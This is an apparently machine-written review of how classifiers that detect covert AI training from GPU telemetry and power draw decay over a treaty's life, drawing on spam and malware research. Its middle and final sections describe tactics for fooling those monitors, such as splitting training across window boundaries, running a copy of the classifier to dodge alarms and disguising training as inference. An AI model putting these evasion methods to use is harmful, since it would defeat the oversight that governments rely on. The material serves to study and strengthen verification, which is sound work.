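# Keeping compute workload classifiers reliable over the life of an AI treaty

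## Workload classifiers and why they go out of date

A workload classifier is a program that estimates, from physical measurements, what kind of work a computer chip is doing. Governments that signed a treaty limiting the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models would want one to help inspectors find out whether a hall full of chips was training a model or doing work that the treaty allows. No treaty uses such a classifier yet, but researchers have built several prototypes, which do well on the kinds of work that their makers recorded. However, a treaty may last for decades, and a classifier that nobody maintains will probably get worse as chips, software and methods of cheating change.

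### Training and inference

An AI model that writes text is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During inference, a chip uses the parameters to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, without changing them. Inference has a prefill phase, in which the chip processes the input, and a decode phase, in which it generates the output piece by piece. Training sets the parameters by repeating three steps many times: the same forward calculation as in inference, a backward calculation that works out how each parameter should change to improve the output, and an optimiser update that applies the changes.

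The backward calculation takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times the energy of inference on it. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it.

The usual argument for restricting training but permitting inference is that the danger comes from new and more capable models, which training produces. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a cap on the total computation in a training run, since the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk of the resulting model. Customers pay for inference on existing models, and a state would give it up far less willingly than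 training. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that nobody has verification tools ready to deploy, so a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down. He adds that the tools would allow them to restart.

A cap applies to a whole run, while a classifier works chip by chip or building by building. Scher and Thiergart would address this by having each data centre report what its chips did. Inspectors would check the report, and the operator would then have to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. The classifier would be one way to check the report.

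### From a reading to an alarm

The easiest signal to collect is the chip's own telemetry, the readings about its condition that it sends to its host computer. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host. Every recent Nvidia graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) provides them, and collecting them does not slow the work down or expose the model, the data or the code. But an operator who controls the software could forge them, so the scheme also needs hardware that makes forgery impossible.

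A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current that a GPU draws, which an inspector can do without the operator's cooperation, and found the optimiser update especially recognisable. A meter can also measure the power of a whole facility. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that such a meter could detect training hidden in declared inference in simulated power traces, provided that the chips trained in step with one another. The detector worked less well when the operator varied the real work in each step. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that power meters give no inside view of the computation. Whoever reads the meter has to infer the job from how the power use changes over time.

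*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how a complete system works. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and sampled the current about 200,000 times a second. A program cuts this stream into five-second windows of about a million samples each and reduces each window to 25 features. These describe the pattern of the current (which frequencies are strong, how the signal swells and fades) and ignore its overall level. The program then computes a score from the features, which rises as the window looks less like the work the operator declared, and compares it with a threshold. To set the threshold, Kimpson scored separate recordings of permitted work and took the value that 95% of those windows stayed below, 0.629.

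The classifier flags any window that scores above the threshold. Windows begin one second apart, and the alarm starts when three out of five successive windows are flagged and stops after five unflagged windows in a row. For example, a stretch of ordinary text generation that scores 0.50 has no effect. If the operator then fits some training between customers' requests and the next three windows score 0.66, 0.67 and 0.67, the alarm starts. Permitted and other workloads can have very similar scores. In Kimpson's tests, permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and all others between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which may have an innocent explanation.

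Two numbers describe how well such a system works. The detection rate is the share of prohibited training that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted work that it flags. Suppose inspectors test a classifier on windows whose contents they know, 100 of prohibited training and 10,000 of permitted work, and it flags 90 of the former and 200 of the latter. The detection rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2%, but 200 of the 290 flags are false. If the inspectors raise the threshold for flagging, the classifier might flag 60 windows of training and 20 of permitted work. Three-quarters of the flags would then be correct, but the classifier would miss 40 windows of training.

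A single chip produces about 6.3 million five-second windows a year, so a false-positive rate of 2% would mean about 126,000 false flags per chip. This is why a rule that ignores isolated flags matters so much. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set the threshold low and accept false alarms, and a cloud company to set it higher to avoid disturbing its customers.

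### Two designs

Most of the prototypes are ordinary classifiers. Inspectors run both training and permitted work on their own chips, label each recording, add whatever disguises they can think of, and fit a program that separates the two groups. The program raises an alarm when work resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari worked this way, as did Gargiulo and Kulp.

Kimpson's system is a signature check, built without any examples of AI training. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's chips, record each kind of work the operator has declared, and fit a program that flags anything unlike the recordings. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared. When the GPU ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the signature check correctly raised an alarm almost the whole time, while a labelled classifier using the same signal raised no alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on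 AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which inspectors record the permitted work on their own hardware. They would not need the temporary access, but they would have to rely on the recordings carrying over to the operator's chips.

The two kinds of classifier therefore need different upkeep. When somebody invents a new disguise, a labelled classifier may need examples of it. The signature check may need nothing, because disguised training would still have to look like one particular declared job, which is harder than merely not looking like training. But when new work is permitted, the signature check needs a new recording at once. Inspectors have to witness the recording, since an operator could otherwise run training during it and so teach the program to accept training. A labelled classifier may handle the new work without changes, but its users cannot tell in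 advance. One that Gargiulo and Kulp had hardened by retraining it with examples of evasion wrongly flagged every window of Kimpson's prefill as training.

The signature check also depends on a stricter treaty that requires operators to declare everything they run. Kimpson declared three activities of one small model. A cloud company serving hundreds of models would have to declare far more, and nobody has tested how the recordings would grow.

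### Three causes of decay

A workload classifier loses accuracy when the data it processes drift away from the examples its developers used, a problem computer scientists call concept drift. Under a treaty, this drift would come from cheating, ordinary technical change and the treaty itself.

The most obvious reason a classifier goes out of date is that operators learn to cheat it. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in a contest between an attacker and a classifier, and in the last round they let the attacker study the classifier's inner workings. The attacker noticed that the classifier relied on windows of five seconds or longer, and scheduled four seconds of training across the join between two windows. Training then took up 40% of the ten seconds but less than half of either window, which pushed the classifier towards labelling both windows as the other work on the chip. Another tactic ran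 a copy of the classifier beside the training and switched to innocent work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30%. Tactics like these beat the classifier up to 94% of the time until its makers retrained it. Rahman and Tajdari rightly regard a stolen classifier as the disaster scenario, but an operator without a copy could still learn a good deal over several years by noticing which jobs lead to inspections. Inspectors would get no warning, because successful evasion produces fewer alarms.

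Permitted work can change without any bad faith. Kimpson fitted a small reference to about four minutes of decode, then applied it to the same decode job on the same chip on other days. The program flagged 29% of the windows, compared with 11% in the rest of the original run. A reference that spanned several days performed much better. When the recordings left out prefill, as they might if an operator added it after an inspector made them, the program flagged all of the prefill.

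New chips look more manageable, at least for labelled classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, trained on eight GPU models, was almost perfect on undisguised work when tested on a ninth, whereas one trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-centre hardware. This suggests that inspectors would benefit from a broad library of recordings. All nine GPUs came from Nvidia, though, and some AI companies run on chips designed by Google or Amazon. Classifiers may also have to handle new model designs. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a program fitted only to training runs of Llama, one family of language models, recognised the training of another family, Qwen. Training of BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary of what the program recognised, and training of an image-recognition network fell well outside it.

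Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, then a scoring procedure rates them and the parameters shift towards whatever did well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself, as an emerging method that relies heavily on inference-style computation. A chip on a reinforcement learning job could look for most of the day like one serving customers. If inspectors label those hours as training, the classifier will start flagging real customer service, but if they label them as inference, it will miss a large part of modern training. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among the categories of their 867 training runs, and Kimpson's recordings contain none, so their results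 do not show how bad the problem is.

These changes mostly cause false alarms, which someone will at least notice. The danger is that inspectors under pressure to stop bothering legitimate operators can easily raise the threshold for flagging a workload, and the classifier will then miss more training.

Lastly, the parties may change what they restrict. In October 2023 the United States ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 and provides for updating it. Erben and colleagues think the Act's notion of cumulative compute also needs clarifying. Changing a threshold like these changes how many flagged chip-hours matter but does not change the classifier.

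A classifier can also go out of date when a treaty changes which kinds of work it restricts. Scher and Thiergart warn that agreements may one day have to cover post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, or inference itself. Inspectors would then have to reverse the label on recordings of that work once marked "permitted", and either retrain the classifier or remove the work from the signature check's reference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on research into new capabilities, from 66% to 20% in their illustration. Such a rule could allow some training and restrict some inference, so even a classifier that accurately told training from inference would not identify the restricted work.

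### The parties, and the position in late 2026

Four parties would have to deal with this. The inspected state declares its workloads and hosts the sensors. The inspectors collect the readings and follow up alarms. An evaluator tests each version of the classifier and reports whether the inspectors may use it. A technical body, either an organ of the treaty or a joint commission of its parties, approves changes. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be both inspector and inspected, so each would want a classifier that detects the other side's violations without flagging its own companies. No such evaluator or technical body exists for AI training.

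The classifiers are research prototypes. Kimpson's was tested on one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests used eight GPUs. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying chip activity from measurements such as power is likely to be difficult against a state, though more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. Baker and colleagues would use power sensors as one of six layers of verification, alongside whistleblowers and national intelligence, but they caution that many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or stress-tested. Monitoring software already runs at scale for the narrower purpose of confirming which chips are where. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

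Governments have started to hold talks on AI, mostly on subjects other than workload classifiers. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump,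 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these announcements limits training or provides for inspections. Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, sets out three complementary approaches to checking AI commitments and calls for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the same newspaper's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the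 foreseeable future".

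## How spam and malware filters decay and are renewed

Nobody has run a workload classifier for long enough to measure how fast it goes out of date. The nearest evidence comes from spam filters and malware detectors, whose maintainers have faced determined evaders for more than twenty years. The research on spam gives the clearer account of how evaders respond to a classifier, and the research on malware measures how much accuracy a classifier loses over months and years.

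### The spammer's cheapest reply

Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned which words the filters flagged. Spammers then padded their messages with harmless words, broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and found new tricks when the filters improved. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game. It pointed out that the usual methods for handling concept drift allow for data that change over time, but not for data that change because of the classifier.

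The defender moves first and installs a standard naive Bayes filter. The filter compares how often each word occurs in past spam and past legitimate mail, and combines these ratios with the overall share of spam to get the odds that a new message is spam. It blocks the message if the odds exceed a threshold, which the defender sets based on how much it gains or loses from each outcome. In one of the paper's settings, a correct decision earns 1 point, a missed spam message loses 1 and a blocked legitimate message loses 10. With these scores, blocking a message is worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam are above 5.5 to 1.

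The spammer moves second and looks for the cheapest set of alterations to a message that brings the odds below the threshold. If that set costs less than the spammer gains by getting the message delivered, the spammer makes the alterations. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

In its second move, the defender allows for this by working out, for each incoming message, which messages a spammer would have disguised to look exactly like it. Let P(x) be the probability that the spammer starts with message x, and A(x) the form in which the spammer sends it. The probability that a piece of spam arrives as x′ is the sum of P(x) over every x for which A(x) = x′.

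An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that all the mail containing the words "free" and "prize" divides as follows, before anyone cheats:

| Other words in the message | Spam | Legitimate | Odds of spam | First filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither "linguistics" nor "conference" | 400 | 10 | 40 to 1 | Blocks |
| "Linguistics" only | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 | Blocks |
| "Conference" only | 16 | 2 | 8 to 1 | Blocks |
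| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | Delivers |

The first filter catches 466 of the 468 spam messages and wrongly blocks 17 of the 18 legitimate ones. Suppose, as in the paper's experiments, that the spammer loses 1 point for each added word and gains 20 for each delivered message. The smallest change that works is to add whichever of the two words is missing, which loses the spammer 1 or 2 points per altered message and gets all 468 spam messages through. The last group then contains 468 spam messages and one legitimate one, and the other three groups contain no spam. A defender who expects this blocks the last group and delivers the rest, which catches all the spam and wrongly blocks one legitimate message instead of 17.

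Dalvi and colleagues ran the same sequence on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated the additions missed 93, and false alarms fell from two to none. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 and the adjusted filter still missed 164.

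A single response by the spammer therefore cut the share of spam a filter caught from about 80% to none. Ordinary differences in the mail did much less damage. When Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on the linguistics mail and tested them on an unrelated collection, they performed only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection.

The two sides also played for many rounds, and in the word-adding version the defender's score kept alternating between two values. The words that spammers added became evidence of spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to them. A defender who retrains only on the latest mail will therefore forget an old trick just before spammers use it again.

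The defender's recovery in these experiments is close to a best case, because each player knew the other's costs and the defender knew exactly how the spammer would reply. The game also runs in rounds, not calendar time, so it cannot show how much a filter decays per month. Real mail has dates, but Fawcett (2004) complained in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers generally treated spam as a fixed sorting problem and that realistic data were hard to acquire and share. Malware researchers have better data, because there are public archives of dated programs.

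### Why a shuffled test hides ageing

Malware researchers usually report a classifier's F1 score, which combines the detection rate D with the precision P, the share of alarms that are correct. The formula is F1 = 2DP / (D + P). A perfect classifier scores 1, and a low detection rate or low precision reduces the score. The imaginary classifier tested earlier on 100 windows of training scores 0.46 at its lower threshold, where it caught 90 of them, and 0.67 at its higher threshold, where it caught 60. Inspectors might still prefer the lower threshold if they cared most about missed training.

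The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common version, the researcher splits the examples into ten parts and repeats the exercise ten times, holding out a different part each time. This method works if future examples resemble current ones. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and after a shuffle nearly every family has members in both the training and test sets. The test therefore mostly measures whether the classifier can recognise relatives of programs it was trained on. The training set also contains programs written after some of those in the test set. A classifier in use cannot be trained on future programs, and it keeps encountering families that did not exist when it was trained.

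*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference for two well-known classifiers, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. Drebin draws a linear boundary between harmful and harmless apps using features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at the pattern of calls an app makes to the operating system. In the shuffled test, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. After training on only the 2014 apps, they scored 0.58 and 0.32 on the apps from 2015 and 2016.

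TESSERACT proposed three rules for a fair test of a malware classifier. Every training example must be older than every test example. The harmful and harmless examples must come from the same period, since otherwise a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which the paper put at about 10% for Android. The paper that introduced MaMaDroid reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, but in a test where 86% of the apps were malware.

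The rules apply directly to workload classifiers. Kimpson's windows overlap, so a developer who shuffled them would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The third rule may be even harder to satisfy, because nobody knows what share of workloads would be prohibited training, and it might be zero.

To compare classifiers that age differently, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. The tester divides the test period into N equal slots, usually months, computes the score f separately for each, and averages along the resulting curve:

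AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months give an AUT of 0.7, the average of 0.8 and 0.6, which are the midpoints between successive scores. A classifier with perfect scores has an AUT of 1. Over the 24 test months, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network using Drebin's features. A classifier that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5, so anyone deciding when to replace a classifier also needs the monthly scores.

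### How fast malware classifiers age

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, followed Drebin and a neural-network version over a longer period, using 259,230 apps. They trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on the next four years without updates. Drebin's quarterly AUT was 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in the first three quarters, then fell to 0.62 in the fourth and 0.50 in the fifth. Its yearly averages were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. The neural network did slightly better than Drebin in the second year and slightly worse in the two after that, so its apparent durability in the earlier study did not last.

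The longest record comes from *LAMDA*, for which Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps dated from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They trained four common kinds of classifier on the apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best, a method that combines many small decision trees, had an F1 score of 97% on held-out apps from those two years. Its F1 score averaged 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 47% on apps from 2018 to 2025.

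The F1 score fell steeply between 2016 and 2017 and again between 2023 and 2024, but was higher in 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. Part of these drops may come from the data, because the collection had little malware for 2017 and from 2023 onwards, and a shortage of malware lowers the F1 score even if the classifier works as well as before. The share of malware that the classifier missed does not depend on how common malware is, and it also rose sharply, from under 2% to 51% and then 64%.

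Meanwhile, the false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.9% and then to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues think this is because harmless apps probably changed less than harmful ones. For an inspectorate, this is the most worrying result in the malware literature, because anyone who judged the classifier by its false alarms would have concluded that it was improving. In this kind of silent failure, a classifier misses prohibited items without raising unusual alarms.

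Classifiers for other kinds of file seem to age more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a detector of Windows malware on three months of data from 2017 and tested it on the next 21 months, where it scored an AUT of 0.80. Its score dropped in January 2018, but the makers of the dataset had deliberately included more malware that was hard to detect in that year's collection. A detector of malicious PDF documents was stable over ten weeks, with an AUT of 0.97, though ten weeks may be too short to show drift. Kan and colleagues attribute the slower ageing to the slower development of Windows and the stable format of PDFs.

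More recent data, mostly from Windows files, support the same conclusion. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files in six formats between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks of data and tested it on the following 12. It caught 94% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files, and they concluded that several weeks of drift had little effect on its performance.

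The same classifier did worse on two special groups of files. One was 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data. The other was 6,315 files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, missed at first and that at least five of them recognised a month or more later. Joyce and colleagues scored the classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and equals the share of malware in the test for one that guesses at random. The score was 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files the antivirus products had initially missed.

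Malware made up half the files in the ordinary test, but only about 2% in the test on evasive files and under 1% in the test on new families, so part of the fall in scores is due to rarity. But rarity cannot explain why scores were so much lower on the evasive files than on the new families, which were rarer still. Age cannot explain it either, because the evasive files came from all 64 weeks, most of which fell in the training period. An up-to-date classifier can still do badly on items that have already fooled other detectors.

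These studies suggest that a classifier trained on a full year of examples might last six to nine months under gradual change before its accuracy drops noticeably, and longer where the technology changes slowly. That estimate rests largely on one training year of Android apps, so it should not carry much weight on its own. A deliberate new evasion may defeat the classifier immediately, so a fixed schedule of updates would not be enough.

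### What retraining buys

The ideal remedy is to label every new item correctly and retrain on all of them each month. Labelling takes a lot of work, since an analyst may have to take a program apart to see what it does. Both *TESSERACT* studies therefore compared full retraining with options that take less work.

One option is active learning, in which analysts label only the few items expected to improve the classifier most. The studies used the most common method, uncertainty sampling, which picks the items whose scores lie closest to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Another option is to have people examine the items that the classifier cannot judge confidently. Kan and colleagues did this by comparing each new app with the training examples and quarantining apps that fitted neither the harmful nor the harmless examples well.

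Over the four test years, they obtained the following results, with the score given as AUT:

| Upkeep | Apps labelled | Apps set aside | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label 5% a month | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
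| Set aside doubtful apps | 0 | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (network) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The first few labels help the most. Labelling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the benefit of labelling them all. Pendlebury and colleagues had found a similar pattern over two years, when 709 well-chosen labels raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.71 and 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs by hand in a day. At that pace, labelling 1% of the apps in the longer study, about 42 a month, would take half a day each month. Labelling all of them, about 4,200 a month, would take about 52 days of work each month.

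Quarantining doubtful apps helped less and was less dependable. It raised the neural network's AUT by 0.12 and Drebin's by 0.04, but set aside roughly one app in six or seven. In the earlier study it helped Drebin considerably but made MaMaDroid slightly worse. People also have to review the quarantined apps eventually, so the method only postpones the labelling. Treaty inspectors would need to follow up a quarantined window of chip activity by questioning the operator or visiting the site.

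A classifier can also catch more malware without new labels if it is made to flag apps more readily. Kan and colleagues did this by raising the proportion of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 95%. This cut the number of malicious apps missed over four years from 13,251 to 5,878, but raised the number of harmless apps flagged from 3,201 to 48,891. A security company would not accept that trade-off, and neither would states that had to explain each false alarm.

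Both studies retrained monthly, so their results don't show how much performance would fall with less frequent retraining. Drebin's quarterly scores allow a rough estimate. A version trained on a full year of data and replaced every nine months would have had almost no drop in its score in 2015, but one replaced every 15 months would have scored 0.50 in its last quarter.

### How far the comparison holds for a treaty

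Evasion should degrade workload classifiers more slowly than malware filters, because there are fewer ways to disguise training. A malware author can rewrite a program almost freely so long as it still does its job, but training always includes the backward calculation and the optimiser update. Ordinary changes in the signal can still degrade a classifier quickly. Kimpson's reference, fitted to a few minutes of recording, raised many more false flags on other days, which is faster decay than any in the malware record.

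The rate of decay also depends on the number of evaders. Antivirus companies face many attackers, who copy each other's tricks and try them out in public. Joyce and colleagues could sample 50,500 new files every week. A treaty's inspectors might face one government that cheats once or twice in a decade. Fewer attempts should mean fewer new disguises and slower decay, but they would also give inspectors very little to learn from, so the decay would be harder to see. It may not follow a smooth monthly curve like Drebin's, since the classifier could perform perfectly on everything inspectors can check until a state uses a disguise it has been saving.

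Unlike the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game, who must send the message, a state can also choose not to cheat. In their model, the gain from a disguise is the value of getting through minus the value of getting caught, and their experiments set the value of getting caught at zero. A state that got caught might lose the treaty and face sanctions. It would therefore cheat less often, which slows decay, but when it did cheat, it would spend far more on the disguise than a spammer would on a single email.

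A state's spending on disguise undermines active learning. A spammer who uses the cheapest adequate disguise ends up just on the safe side of the threshold, where uncertainty sampling looks for items to label. A state can spend more and make its training look like very ordinary permitted work. The classifier would then misclassify the window with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling would not select it for labelling. The malware results for small labelling budgets are therefore probably too optimistic for a treaty.

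A state may also know the classifier better than any spammer knows a spam filter. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides had full knowledge, which they admitted was unrealistic for email. In a treaty between rivals, the assumption could be nearly true, because each party would want to examine the classifier before allowing its use on its own companies. A cheating state would then be as well placed as Rahman and Tajdari's best-informed attacker, and its knowledge, like its resources, would make the classifier decay faster.

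Inspectors lack confirmed cases more than anything else. Malware defenders also have to wait for labels. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before having files they believed harmless scanned again, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. But those labels do arrive, because about 70 products examine the same file and some of its victims complain. Secret training has no victims who would notice it, so inspectors would have to wait for a whistleblower, an intelligence report or a successful inspection, and misses would go unrecorded in the meantime. Even the malware figures probably undercount misses, since a harmful file that no product ever recognises is recorded as harmless.

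Inspectors partly make up for this by recording disguised training on their own chips, which gives them plenty of examples of evasions they have thought of. But they most need to know how often the classifier misses evasions they have not thought of, and these recordings cannot be used to measure that.

Finally, an antivirus company can release a new version whenever it likes, and its customers accept the risk of a faulty one, such as the CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. If treaty parties have to approve each version, a classifier will go longer between updates and lose more accuracy in that time. Yearly approval would probably be tolerable if the only problem were gradual change, but not if a state studied each new version as soon as it had a copy. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments needed only one move to defeat the standard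 filter completely. A state that found a disguise in the first month could use it for the other eleven, even if inspectors discovered it in the second, unless the treaty allowed them to change the classifier sooner.

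## What repeated rounds of evasion and retraining did to GPU classifiers

In the spam game, an evader who knew the filter beat it in one move, and a defender who expected that move recovered most of the loss. Rahman and Tajdari (June 2026) and Gargiulo and Kulp (September 2026) played a similar game on GPUs, with the evader hiding training instead of spam. Both pairs' final classifiers caught nearly all the training hidden by evasions the classifiers had been trained on. Against unfamiliar evasions, the share they caught ranged from less than half to all of it.

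### Five rounds against telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre processor. Of the 867 runs that trained a model, 421 included attempts to disguise the training. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs total about 117 hours of GPU time.

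The program reduces a stretch of the nine telemetry readings, typically 30 seconds long, to 166 features, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, then classifies the work as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest distinguishes training from other AI work. The second forest does not receive the absolute levels of power and memory use, so matching the levels typical of an inference chip does not help an operator disguise training at this stage.

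In each of the five rounds, the researchers designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses and measured how much of the disguised training it caught. They then retrained it on recordings of the new disguises, and in two rounds they also gave it new features. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would do against an evasion nobody had catalogued, they left one family out of its training data, retrained it on the others, tested it on the missing family, and repeated this for each family.

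The table gives the detection rates. Each range runs from the best-hidden evasion of the round to the worst-hidden.

| Round | What the evaders tried | Previous version | Retrained, seen evasions | Retrained, unseen evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
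| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier disguises | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguising training that spans several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The 100% column shows only that the classifier recognised a disguise after being trained on recordings of it. For a treaty, the column for the previous version matters more, because inspectors would have to keep using that version until the parties approved a new one. In every round, the best new disguise hid at least 29% of the model training from the previous version, and in rounds 1 and 5 it hid 94%.

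Retraining the classifier on one round's disguises did not reliably prepare it for the next round's. In round 3, the classifier retrained on the first two rounds' disguises caught 48–57% of the AI training hidden under new ones, while the original classifier, which had been trained on no disguises, caught 52–60%. Retraining helped more in round 4, where the worst single-GPU detection rate was 19% for the original classifier and 83% for the retrained one. But the original had already caught everything in two of that round's three single-GPU families, so weak disguises partly explain the better result. Rahman and Tajdari wrote both the disguises and the classifier, and by round 4 they may have been running out of ideas for new disguises.

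This makes the column for unseen evasions hard to interpret. The worst result in each round rose from 59% to 80%, 87% and 98%, then fell to 43% once the attacker could study the classifier. The test is also generous, because the classifier had always been trained on other evasions from the same round, which the same two people had devised at about the same time. The inspectors' recordings might contain nothing similar to a government's disguise, so the results for the previous version are probably a better guide to how a classifier would perform the first time it faced one.

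Averaged over the families, the classifier detected 95.2% of training under unseen evasions, or 92.2% if the average includes the two families whose attackers knew its inner workings. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the earlier study's average as 98.2%, but that is its accuracy over the whole collection, most of which is undisguised.) The classifier detected more than 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 families. It did worst on a round-1 family that kept the chip's activity low (59.1%) and a round-5 family that hid a light form of training (42.6%).

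The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging, since large training runs need thousands of chips working together. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training even in multi-GPU families it had not seen before. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data in a distinctive pattern, which gives the classifier an additional signal that an evader would have to disguise. However, the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, and the largest model it trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to remain distinctive, but they did not test this, or test evaders who write their own low-level code for the chip.

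The study's main gap is its reporting on false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari give one false-positive rate, 3.06%, for the whole collection, and do not say how it changed as they hardened the classifier. At that rate, inspectors who judged each half-minute separately would get about 88 false flags a day from every chip doing only permitted work. Each round of hardening could easily raise the rate, because it teaches the classifier that some recordings resembling permitted work are training. In round 5 the researchers also added more recordings of ordinary inference on data-centre chips, a sensible precaution when retraining on disguised workloads.

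### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp ran a single round, using a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads, covering 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Another 680 recordings contained training under four kinds of disguise. The hardest disguise hid low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters.

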